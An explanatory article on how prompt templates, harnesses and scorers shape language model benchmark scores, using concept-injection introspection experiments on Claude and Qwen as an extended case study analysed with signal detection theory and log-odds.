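# Prompt sensitivity and real capability gaps in language model evaluations

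## How a test score is produced and what it is taken to show

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It writes by repeatedly picking a piece and adding it to the text. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers, and usually report the percentage of correct answers. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) observe in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that people use these percentages to judge what a model can do, whether it is fit for deployment and whether it needs special rules.

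Prompt sensitivity is a problem for this use of test scores. A prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, including instructions, background, examples and the question itself. A model's answers can change when the prompt changes but the task does not. In one experiment, a model reported concepts injected into its internal activations 0.3% of the time, and 39.9% of the time when one document was added to the prompt. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that the test failed to bring it out. Following one question through a test helps show how both are possible.

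### From the dataset to the model

ARC-Easy is a collection of real grade-school science questions. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running such tests, uses one about the main material of Earth's core as its example. The dataset contains the question, four options (basalt, iron, magma, quartz) and the answer key, B.

A prompt template, the fixed wording and layout into which the test inserts each question, turns this record into text. One common template prints the question, lists the options under the letters A to D and ends with "Answer:". The cloze template leaves out the options, so the model receives the question and "Answer:", and the test tries each option after it. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) also tests a hybrid, which lists the options without letters and compares the full answer texts.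 The template's writer also makes smaller choices, such as whether to use "Question:" or "Q:", "A." or "(A)", and whether to put an instruction at the top.

Software then splits the prompt into tokens, the words, word fragments and punctuation marks that make up the model's vocabulary. Most tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as two different tokens, so the "B" in the list of options may be a different token from the "B" that follows "Answer:". OLMES puts a space before each option letter so that the two tokens match.

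The model uses the token sequence to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. As an invented example, suppose that after "Answer:" it gives B 0.45, C 0.30, A 0.10 and D 0.05, with the remaining 0.10 spread over all other tokens. These probabilities do not settle whether the model knows what Earth's core consists of. A scorer, which can be a rule, a program or a second model, still has to convert them into a mark of right or wrong.

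### Marking by probability and marking by text

A scorer can compare the probabilities of the options and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. With letters this is simple. B has the highest probability of the four, so the answer counts as correct. In the cloze format an option may run to several tokens, and the scorer needs the probability of the whole string y after the prompt x. Biderman and colleagues give the formula as a sum of logarithms:

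log P(y | x) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The option with the highest summed log-probability is taken as the model's answer. Each extra token multiplies an option's probability by a number below one, so the raw sum favours short options. A six-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a total probability of about 0.016, so it ranks below a one-token answer at 0.02, although each of its tokens was far more probable. Evaluators correct for this by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens or characters. Another correction subtracts the option's log-probability without the question, which removes the advantage of phrases that are likely in any context. Gu and colleagues compared these methods on 15 models and ten benchmarks and found no overall winner, so OLMES prescribes different methods for different benchmarks.

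The choice between letters and cloze isn't neutral either. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models in both formats. On ARC-Challenge, the harder companion of ARC-Easy, the models averaged 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with cloze. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most likely continuation of a short scene, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with cloze. A question worded "which of the following" makes poor sense without the options, whereas continuing a scene is close to what the models learned to do in training.

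The other way of marking is to let the model write and then read the answer off the text. The score then depends on how the tokens are chosen. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. With the invented numbers above, greedy decoding produces B every time and earns full marks, while sampling produces B in 45% of attempts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that if a model's probability of the right answer to true/false questions is spread evenly between one third and one, its expected score is 67% with sampling and 75% with greedy decoding. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the average probability of the right answer and the second measures how often the right answer is the more probable one.

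The scorer must then find the answer in what the model wrote, usually with a search pattern. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, once on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K test set and scored the same outputs with three patterns. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37%, and taking the number after the benchmark's own answer marker gave 87.87%. A looser pattern, which searched for certain phrases and equals signs, gave 54.59%. Extraction is harder still when models write out long reasoning before they answer. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows one output from which one rule extracts a candidate answer inside the reasoning and another extracts a different answer from the final line.

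A judging model can replace the pattern. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) give the judge the question, the correct answer and the response, and ask whether the response matches the correct answer in meaning. Their judge agreed closely with human annotators. But a judge is also a language model, and its errors affect the score along with those of the model under test.

### Base models, instruction-tuned models and worked examples

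Which way of marking suits a model depends on its training. A base model has completed only the first and largest stage of training, learning to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Chat products use instruction-tuned models, which are trained further on instructions and suitable responses. A base model given the question about Earth's core may continue with another quiz question, because quiz questions often come in lists. *Look at the Text* (2024) says evaluators ranked option probabilities for models such as GPT-3 because these models followed instructions too poorly for their free text to be interpretable.

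That reason no longer applies to instruction-tuned models. Such a model may open with "The answer is", so the letter with the highest probability as the first token may not be the letter it goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two and concluded that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent the written answers. Many commercial models also do not expose these probabilities. Partly for this reason, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) marked the letter each model wrote in *INCLUDE-2.0*, a factual benchmark in 91 languages. They concede that their scores may mix knowledge of regional facts with skill at following an answer format.

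The prompt can make up for some of what a base model lacks. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and perhaps an instruction. A few-shot prompt adds solved questions before it, five of them in a "5-shot" test. These examples show the model the task and the form of an answer without changing its weights. Qian and colleagues compared ways of testing 26 small base models during training and found 5-shot prompts more informative than zero-shot prompts in 70% of paired comparisons. But evaluators must also choose the examples. OLMES specifies five hand-picked examples per benchmark and balances their answers to avoid, say, four As and one B. Examples also only partly make up for a format that suits the task poorly. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, models given as many as ten examples in the less suitable format often still scored lower than in the better one.

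### The score as a function

The last step is to average over items, and even this can affect the score. According to Biderman and colleagues, results on MMLU, a benchmark of 57 academic and professional subjects, differ by several points depending on whether one averages over questions or over subjects.

For a given set of questions, then, a score is a function of four arguments:

S(model, prompt, harness, scorer)

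The harness is the software around the model during a test. It handles prompts, tools, memory and the number of attempts, and sets limits such as the maximum response length. Changing any of the last three arguments can change S while the model stays the same. In another of Verma's experiments, Qwen3-8B scored 93.18% on GSM8K when the harness allowed 1,024 tokens per response, but 0.08% when it allowed only eight, because nearly every response was cut off before the answer. A limit of 256 tokens is more misleading, because the resulting 51.55% looks like an ordinary mediocre score even though 59.2% of the responses were cut short.

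It is not always obvious which argument has changed. Switching from letters to cloze removes the options from the prompt and also changes which strings the scorer compares. Biderman and colleagues separated the two changes on MMLU by keeping the lettered options in the prompt but comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts instead of the letters. Changing the scorer alone lowered the score of Mistral-7B, an open base model, from 58.6% to 48.3%.

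People who report a score name the model and the benchmark but usually leave out the prompt, and often the harness and the scorer too. Gu and colleagues say that this makes a statement like "model X scores Y on ARC-Challenge" generally uninterpretable. For Llama2-13B, an open model from Meta, they found ARC-Challenge scores between 48.8% and 67.6% in different sources. On one public leaderboard it scored 59.4%, about the same as the newer Llama3-8B at 60.2%. Meta's own figures for the two models, from a prompt with lettered options, were 67.6% and 78.6%. The newer model therefore appears to bring almost no progress on this test in the first source and an eleven-point gain in the second. As for the harness, Verma cites a survey of papers whose researchers ran models on their own machines. Among those that released no code, about 36% named the software that executed the model.

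Using the same setup for every model makes the comparison consistent, but the ranking can still depend on which setup is chosen. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian base models under two setups, each applied identically to all six. Both setups used 5-shot prompts but differed in template, normalisation, metric and averaging. One ranking was largely the reverse of the other.

### Two opposite errors

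A model's capability is what it can do under suitable conditions, as opposed to what it did on one test. A capability estimate based on S can be too high or too low.

An evaluator can conclude that a model lacks an ability when the prompt failed to bring it out. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a base model can translate from French, and each prompt contains only a French sentence followed by "Output:". The model continues in French and scores 0 out of 50, so the tester reports that it cannot translate. It would have scored 45 if each prompt had started with three example translations.

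GPT-NeoX-20B, an open base model with 20 billion parameters, scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy in the cloze format and 26.5% with lettered options, where guessing gives about 25%. Biderman and colleagues read the model's outputs and found that it was failing to follow the task and the answer format. They argue that if only the lettered format had been used, researchers could plausibly have dismissed the model's training data as worthless and spent a great deal of time looking for a nonexistent fault.

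The opposite error is to credit a model with an ability when its success came from the prompt or the scorer. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can date paintings from a description of their style, but the template includes each painting's museum label, which gives the year. The model copies the year and scores 98%, and the tester concludes that it can date paintings by style. Real cases are subtler. Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models reached misleadingly high accuracy on multiple-choice tests after the experimenters had removed part or all of the question, so those scores did not come from understanding what the question asked.

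Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, list prompt sensitivity among the factors that confound estimates of capability. They also name contamination, where test questions have leaked into the training data, as a cause of overestimates. Contamination affects the model rather than the prompt or scorer.

### Sampling error

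A longer test prevents neither error. What it reduces is sampling error, the part of a score that comes from which questions happened to be in the test. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar ones. For a test of n independent questions, each marked right or wrong, with a proportion s correct, the standard error is

√(s(1 − s)/n)

With 100 questions and a score of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, from about 40% to 60%. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard error. With the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge and the same score, it is about 1.5 points.

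Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in one language will tend to fail it in the others. Taking this into account, Miller found a standard error of 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 from the simple calculation. Sampling the model's output also adds noise. Evaluators can reduce this noise by having the model answer each question several times, but doing so does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions.

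All of this assumes a fixed prompt, harness and scorer. The formula estimates how much the score would vary with other questions in the same template, not how much it would vary with the same questions in another template. For GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC-Easy, the 95% interval was 1.8 points either way in both formats, but the scores in the two formats were 45.9 points apart. On a test of 100 questions, a 3-point shift under a new template may be due to chance, but a 40-point shift is too large to be explained by sampling. OLMES, by Gu and colleagues, samples 1,000 questions from most benchmarks that have more than 1,500, because differences in prompt formatting and similar choices would generally outweigh any precision gained from the remaining questions.

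## One added document: reports of injected concepts go from 0.3% to 39.9%

The increase from 0.3% to 39.9% comes from research on whether language models can report on their own internal states. Researchers put a known state into the model and check whether its report matches. Asking alone is not enough, because the model can imitate the many human descriptions of thoughts and feelings in its training text, whatever is happening inside it.

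### Concept injection in Claude

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A concept such as bread corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of possible activations, and adding a vector in that direction makes the model more likely to write about bread. In concept injection, researchers add such a vector and ask the model whether it detects anything.

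Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this on nine models from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The results first appeared in October 2025, together with Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary for general readers. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations produced by the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. The injection ran from just before this question until the end of the answer.

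A second model graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed a detection, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could write "bread" because of the injected vector and then infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 control trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one.

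Weak injections usually went unreported, and very strong ones produced garbled text or text that kept returning to the concept. Anthropic describes a "sweet spot" between the two. In one failed trial with the concept "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting an injected thought and then wrote that the ocean remained calm, so the vector had affected the answer without producing a correct report.

The prompt mattered here too. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the set-up, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%. But only two of the 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

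### The protocol for Qwen

In December 2025 Theia Vogel, who blogs as vgel, ran a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and described it in the post *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*. Vogel and three colleagues then expanded the post into a paper, *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), which used nine concepts instead of two and tested many more prompts. They left the model's weights unchanged, whereas some other researchers have trained models to report injections.

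The protocol has five steps:

1. The researchers make a vector for each concept. For cats, they compare the model's activations on "Please talk about cats" with those on "Please talk about anything" and extract the main direction of difference. As a check, they add the vector while the model writes, and the model starts to talk about cats.
2. They give the model a first user message, which describes the experiment, and a fixed reply that contains only a pair of brackets. While the model processes this text, they add the vector at layers 21 to 42 of its 64 layers.
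3. They remove the vector. Its effects remain in the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. The model draws on this cache when it processes later tokens.
4. They add a second user message, which asks "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?", and the first words of the reply, "The answer is".
5. They read the probability that the next token is "yes" and compare it with the probability in an identical run without the injection.

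In Lindsey's experiment the vector was still active while the model answered, so a shift towards "yes" might have been a side effect of the vector acting directly on the computation that chose the words. Removing the vector before the question rules this out. Qwen also can't infer the injection from odd wording in its earlier reply, because the researchers fixed that reply in advance. The visible text is the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer must come through the cache.

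Reading the probability also reveals very small effects. When vgel injected "cat" and let the model answer, it said no thought had been injected, but the probability of "yes" had risen from 0.150% to 0.522%. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues point out in *latent introspection and other open source introspection* that measuring such shifts by sampling would take thousands of answers for each prompt.

### What the document changed

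The document that raised the rate of reports starts by telling the model that it may have heard it cannot introspect, and that this is incorrect. It then explains how information flows up through a language model's layers and forward from earlier tokens to later ones, and ends with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The table gives the probability of "yes" without and with an injection.

| Injected concept | No document | With the document |
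|---|---|---|
| "cat", single run | 0.150% → 0.522% | 0.757% → 53.125% |
| "bread", single run | 0.150% → 0.193% | 0.757% → 20.215% |
| Average of nine concepts | 0.2% → 0.3% | 0.8% → 39.9% |

The first two rows come from vgel and the third from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who trained ten versions of each vector. The document increased the effect of injection, not just the overall probability of "yes". For "cat", injection multiplied the odds of "yes" against "no" by about 3.5 without the document and by about 150 with it. Injection barely changed the answers to unrelated factual questions, although *Introspection or entropy?* attributes similar shifts in 14 open models to how confident each model's yes/no answer was beforehand.

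The 39.9% is an average probability, equal to the expected share of "yes" answers under sampling. With greedy decoding and the document in the prompt, the model would always answer "yes" after the "cat" injection, where "yes" has a probability of 53% and "no" has 47%. It would always answer "no" after the "bread" injection, although the probability of "yes" had risen from under 1% to 20%.

The figure also depends on the choice of concepts. vgel and colleagues chose the nine from a longer list, partly because the model detected them well, so the average for arbitrary concepts may be lower. Lindsey chose 50 words at random. This is one reason that 39.9% for Qwen and 20% for Claude are not comparable. Another is that Claude had to write a coherent answer that named the right concept, while Qwen only had to give some probability to one word.

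The choice of layers also mattered. vgel searched for the layer range that gave the highest probability of "yes" after a "cat" injection and chose layers 18 to 33. With the document, that probability reached 89% for "cat" and 73% for "bread", which was not used in the search. Under the same settings, the vectors no longer made the model talk about cats or bread when it was asked what it was thinking about, and vgel had no firm explanation for this.

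The document is several hundred tokens long, and because it is in the first user message, the researchers inject the concept over all of those tokens too. So the model receives both an argument that introspection is possible and a much longer stretch of altered text. To separate the two, vgel replaced the document with the same number of tokens of lorem ipsum, a meaningless Latin filler text. After a "cat" injection, the probability of "yes" reached only 4.2% with lorem ipsum, compared with 53.1% with the real document, so length alone explains little of the effect for that question.

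### Four framings and six documents

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then made 24 prompts by combining four framings with six choices of document. Each framing is a short description of the experiment with a matching question.

The correct framing describes the researcher as injecting concepts into the model's activations. The incorrect framing describes the researcher as having fine-tuned the model's weights to make a concept more prominent. The vague framing mentions only that the researcher can somehow make a concept more salient, and includes the question "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?" The poetic framing mentions concepts that echo and linger, without describing a mechanism.

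The first document option was no document, and the second was the document arguing for introspection. The other four were roughly the same length: lorem ipsum, a poetic text about attention, a cheerful text about balcony gardening, and a short history of introspection in human psychology.

To compare the prompts, the researchers used balanced accuracy, which counts correct yes answers and correct no answers equally:

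balanced accuracy = ½ [P(yes | injection) + P(no | no injection)]

Chance is 50%. With the correct framing and no document, the two probabilities are 0.3% and 99.8%, which average to about 50%. With the document, they are 39.9% and 99.2%, which average to about 70%. The rise from 0.3% to 39.9% thus corresponds to a gain of about 20 points in balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy under three of the framings was as follows.

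| Framing | No document | Document arguing for introspection | Other documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (activations) | 50% | 70% | at most 57% |
| Incorrect (fine-tuned weights) | about 52% | 84% | at most 61% |
| Vague | 68% | 72–84% | 72–84%, highest with lorem ipsum |

In the first two rows, the document arguing for introspection helped far more than any other text. Length, a cheerful tone and the topic of introspection cannot fully explain this, because the comparison documents shared those features. A simple explanation would be that the model already had the ability and needed an accurate account of how to use it. *Latent Introspection* credited the gain to "accurate information about AI introspection mechanisms" in its conference abstract, but the latest version describes the document as one arguing that introspection is possible.

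The second row is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation. Nobody had fine-tuned the model, so the correct answer to a question about fine-tuning was strictly "no". But the scorer counted "yes" as correct whenever there had been an injection, and by that measure the false account did better than the true one when the document was included. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude that the model could not tell what kind of intervention they had made. False information did hurt in one of vgel's runs, though that run tested only one concept. When the prompt falsely said that the injection covered only the text between the brackets, the probability of "yes" after a "cat" injection fell from 53% to 22%.

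The vague framing replaces a few sentences and adds no document, yet it brings balanced accuracy to 68%, almost as high as the correct framing reaches with several hundred extra tokens. But this small edit also changes the question. "Do you detect an injected thought?" is about something done to the model, while the vague version is about whether a concept seems salient, and steering vectors ordinarily make concepts salient. The model could answer correctly because the concept is still active in its cache, without any information that someone put it there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. If the two questions test different things, part of the 18-point difference comes from the change in task rather than from prompt sensitivity.

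Lorem ipsum then raised the result under the vague framing from 68% to 84%, although it could not have taught the model anything about introspection. One possible reason is that it provided more text over which to inject the concept. A longer injection might help the model answer a question about salience more than one about tampering, but the experiment did not vary document length and injection length separately.

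Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer two explanations for why the vague question works better, but they tested neither. Training may have taught the model to deny having internal states, and describing injected thoughts may trigger that denial while mentioning salience does not. Or the model may find it easier to represent "what seems prominent right now" than "what was done to my activations".

Extra text does not always help. With the correct framing and the poetic document, the model gave "yes" a probability of 47% without an injection, and injecting a concept lowered that probability. The same prompts also worked differently in two larger models. In one of them, the document arguing for introspection reduced accuracy.

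### The signal before the last layers

The model might answer "no" because no information about the injection reached the point where it answers. To check, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens to read the model's intermediate layers. Normally, only the last layer's output goes through the final matrix, which turns activations into a score for every token. The logit lens applies that matrix to an earlier layer's output, as if the model stopped there. They added up the probabilities of several forms of "yes", including the Chinese 是, because intermediate layers do not reliably favour the exact form that the final answer would use.

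The injection ended at layer 42, but the runs with and without it did not differ until about layer 48. The difference was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% under the best prompts. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. So the activations can contain information that an evaluator would miss by reading only the answer. vgel and colleagues suggest that Lindsey's 20% may likewise understate the signal inside Claude, but they could not check this without access to Claude's activations.

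It is less clear that the last layers suppress a correct report. The model never learned to answer from layer 60, so the high probability of "yes" that the logit lens shows there is partly a product of the method. vgel warns that the lens can mislead, and found a smaller rise in "yes" in roughly the same layers without an injection. Only the difference between the runs with and without injection is evidence of detection. A stronger test would change the last layers and measure whether correct answers became more common without more false alarms. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not intervene on these layers, and leave open whether the drop comes from the first stage of training, later training or the strangeness of the question.

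### Which concept was it?

A model that detects an injection may still be unable to name the concept. Qwen could not name it unaided. When vgel supplied the beginning of an answer, up to where the name should come, the probability of "cat" reached only about 0.5%, even in the intermediate layers.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts, with "no injection" as a tenth option, and asked for a number. They repeated each trial with the list in five different orders, so that a preference for a position would not look like knowledge. They then measured how much the model's choice j revealed about the injected concept i, using mutual information:

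I = Σ P(i, j) log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

The sum runs over all pairs of the nine concepts, leaving out "no injection". The result ranges from 0 bits, if the choice is unrelated to the injected concept, to log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, if the choice is always right. The best of the 24 prompts, which combined the poetic framing with the history of human introspection, gave 1.66 bits, roughly enough to narrow nine equally likely concepts down to three. Under the correct framing, the document arguing for introspection raised the figure from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. These figures come from the logit lens at layer 62, and like the "yes" signal, the information declined before the final output.

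Accuracy varied widely by concept. Under the best prompt, the model picked "programming" in 99.9% of the trials when it was injected, "death" in 89% and "truth" in 86%, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". Under the correct framing with the document arguing for introspection, accuracy for "death" fell to 6%. Accuracy for "programming" was still 99.7%, but the model chose that answer in 43% of all trials, so some of its success came from a preference for the answer.

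"Cat" had produced the clearest detection in the original post, so a model can detect an injection without identifying its content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) similarly conclude in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that large open models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably say what. Lederman and Mahowald also argue that picking the right concept from a list shows only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them. Shuffling the numbers rules out the possibility that the model merely tends to write the injected word. But a trace of "programming" in the cache could still make the matching item on the list stand out, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge.

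Across the 24 prompts, the model tended to identify injected concepts better under prompts that made it more likely to answer "yes" after an injection, with a correlation of 0.68. This correlation does not account for how often the model answered "yes" without an injection. Identification was best where detection was at chance, meaning the model was about as likely to answer "yes" without an injection as with one.

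## Answering yes more often and detecting better

A model can report injections often and still detect them poorly. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated their experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model from Meta. With the document arguing for introspection in the prompt, Llama gave "yes" an average probability of about 73% after an injection, compared with 39.9% for Qwen. Without an injection, Llama's probability was 97%. The document had made Llama likely to answer "yes" in both cases, and its balanced accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, below chance.

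### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates a readiness to say "yes" from an ability to tell two situations apart. It assumes that each trial gives the observer evidence that varies at random but is higher on average when the signal is present. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion increases both hits and false alarms. To get more hits at the same false-alarm rate, the observer needs evidence that separates the two situations better.

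The theory expresses this separation, or sensitivity, as d′ ("d-prime"), and the position of the criterion as c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A positive c means a bias towards "no", and a negative c means a bias towards "yes". An observer with 31% hits and 7% false alarms has a d′ of about 1, and so does an observer with 93% hits and 69% false alarms. The second observer says "yes" far more often but is no better at detecting the signal.

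Applied to Qwen's averages, the formulas give the following:

| Prompt | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.13 | 2.81 |
| Document arguing for introspection | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.15 | 1.33 |

By this measure, the document made Qwen both more sensitive and less reluctant to say "yes". Qwen was still strongly biased towards "no", however. Its balanced accuracy was 70%, whereas an unbiased observer with a d′ of 2.15 would reach 86%.

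These values are less exact than they look. The first d′ is unstable because z changes quickly when rates are near zero. With rounding, the true hit rate could be from 0.25% to 0.35% and the true false-alarm rate from 0.15% to 0.25%, so d′ could be anywhere between 0 and 0.27. The inputs are also average probabilities, not counts of yes and no decisions, and a d′ calculated from averages generally differs from the average of separate d′ values. In vgel's single runs, d′ with the document was about 2.5 for "cat" and 1.6 for "bread".

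When a model has no false alarms, d′ has no finite value, because z(0) is minus infinity. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests, Qwen3-235B, a much larger Qwen model, detected 53.9% of injections at its best layer and had no false alarms in 30 control trials. But zero out of 30 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 10%. d′ would be 1.4 if the true rate were 10% and 2.4 if it were 1%.

### The same results in log-odds

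Percentages can hide large changes when a probability is close to 0 or 100%. The log-odds of "yes" are ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is its probability. They are 0 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely and have no upper or lower limit. Adding 1.25 to the log-odds raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 78%, but from 0.15% to only about 0.5%.

The next table converts vgel's "cat" runs. The last row gives the average for unrelated factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, asked with the same injection and with the document in the prompt.

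| Prompt | "Yes" without → with injection | Log-odds without injection | Change from injection | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.150% → 0.522% | −6.5 | +1.25 | 0.4 |
| Document | 0.757% → 53.125% | −4.9 | +5.0 | 2.5 |
| Document, false statement of where the injection is | 3.296% → 22.266% | −3.4 | +2.1 | 1.1 |
| Lorem ipsum of the same length | 0.020% → 4.199% | −8.5 | +5.4 | 1.8 |
| Factual questions, with document | 0.001% → 0.005% | −11.5 | about +1.6 | about 0.4 |

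Without any injection, the document raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.6. If the injection had still added only 1.25, the probability of "yes" would have been about 2.6%. It reached 53% because the injection now added 5.0. A general readiness to say "yes" therefore explains little of the increase.

It is less clear that the document's argument made the injection more effective. In log-odds, the injection had a slightly larger effect with lorem ipsum than with the document. Lorem ipsum looks like a weak substitute in percentages because it had made "yes" much less likely before the injection, which kept the final probability low. In log-odds, the longer stretch of altered text could account for the whole increase from 1.25 to 5.0, and the document's argument may only have raised the starting point.

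On the d′ scale, the document still scores higher than lorem ipsum, 2.5 to 1.8. The two scales give different results because d′ assumes normally distributed evidence, while a difference in log-odds corresponds to a logistic distribution, which has thicker tails. Two probabilities per prompt aren't enough to tell which assumption fits. To find out, researchers would have to vary how readily the model says "yes" within each prompt and plot hits against false alarms. The wording matters on both scales, though. A false statement about the location of the injection cut its effect from 5.0 to 2.1, even though the prompt was almost the same length.

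### Can an injection cause a "yes" without detection?

Signal detection theory assumes that the observer uses the same criterion whether or not the signal is present. An injection may break this assumption, because it changes the computation that produces the answer. If it pushes the model towards answering "yes" to any question, the hit rate rises, but the false-alarm rate stays the same because researchers measure it without an injection. The calculated d′ then rises even if the model has detected nothing.

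Researchers can check for this by asking unrelated questions during an injection. Lindsey did so with Claude and found no increase in wrong "yes" answers. The author of *Introspection or entropy?* objects that counting answers is too coarse. If an injection moves the log-odds of "yes" from −10 to −5, the model still says "no" more than 99% of the time. The author therefore compared changes in log-odds:

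introspection score = change on the detection question − change on factual questions

The experiment covered 14 open models, 50 concepts, seven layers and five injection strengths. A typical factual question was "Is the Earth flat?" The average score was 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to 0.163, so on average injection moved the factual answers about as much as the answers about injected thoughts. Scores for individual models ranged from 4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 for one with 32 billion, so an average near zero doesn't show that each model lacks the ability.

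The author found a simpler pattern behind these differences. The more strongly a model favoured "no" before the injection, the more the injection moved it towards "yes". This suggests that injections make the model less certain, moving its log-odds towards zero. If so, they should also move the model towards "no" on questions with an obvious "yes" answer. The author tested this with questions such as "Is the Earth round?" and "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" Results for individual models were mixed. Qwen-14B became more likely to say that an injected trial was a control trial, and Mistral-123B moved towards "yes" on the factual questions. Across all questions, however, strong preferences in either direction tended to shrink.

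In another test, the author asked about a specific concept, such as "oceans", and injected either that concept or a very different one, such as "masquerades". No model was significantly more likely to say "yes" when the concepts matched. The author concludes that an injection first makes the answer uncertain enough for a "yes", and that the still-active vector then makes the model name the concept. The author calls this second step "concept leakage".

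The mismatch test is good evidence that these models did not recognise the concept, but weaker evidence that they detected nothing, because a model that noticed a disturbance without knowing its content might also answer "yes" to both questions. The factual questions test that possibility better.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found an even closer match between the two kinds of question in Llama-3.1-8B. They told the model that they might inject a thought while it read a particular sentence, and counted a detection whenever the injection raised the log-odds of "YES" against "NO" above the usual value. With a strong injection at the first layer, accuracy was 97.3%, but the log-odds rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on factual questions. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01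 on average.

These results do not fit compression well, because the model's usual log-odds on the detection question were −3.96 and injections at layer 8 or later lowered them further on average. Hahami and colleagues instead describe a shift that affects all yes/no questions equally. Either account would explain a "yes" without detection, but they call for different controls. On a question that starts near even odds, a uniform shift would move the log-odds noticeably, while compression would hardly change them.

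### Replies from the Qwen experiments

In the comments on *Introspection or entropy?*, one of the Qwen researchers pointed out that its experiments, unlike the Qwen experiments, left the vector active while the models answered. This adds noise to the computation that chooses between "yes" and "no", and it makes concept leakage possible. But removing the vector before the models answer does not fully resolve the objection, because Hahami and colleagues injected only while the model read the sentence and still found equal changes on both kinds of question.

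Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked control questions after an injection. Where the answer was clearly yes or clearly no, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. This alone doesn't answer the objection about scale, because a rise from 0.001% to 0.2% is a change of more than 5 in log-odds. In the last row of the log-odds table, a "cat" injection with the same prompt added 5.0 on the detection question and about 1.6 on the factual questions (between about 1.1 and 2.4, allowing for rounding). Compression would produce a larger change on the factual questions, because the model was far more certain about them.

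Compression towards even odds also can't raise the probability of "yes" above 50%. With the layers that vgel selected for the strongest effect, a model that had strongly preferred "no" gave "yes" a probability of 89% after a "cat" injection. Something must have pushed the model towards "yes" rather than only making it less certain.

Injection shifted Qwen's answers to questions it often gets wrong much more than its answers to simple factual ones. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked four such questions, including "Do snakes have eyelids?", and found changes of up to 25.8 points. Under several prompts, injection affected these questions more than the question about injected thoughts. This is partly because a small change in log-odds has a larger effect on probability when a model is near even odds. A change of 25.8 points can correspond to as little as 1.1 in log-odds, whereas the rise from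 0.8% to 39.9% corresponds to 4.4. The main result with the document is therefore hard to dismiss as general uncertainty. But a modest rise under some other prompt is weak evidence of introspection if the model was already unsure how to answer.

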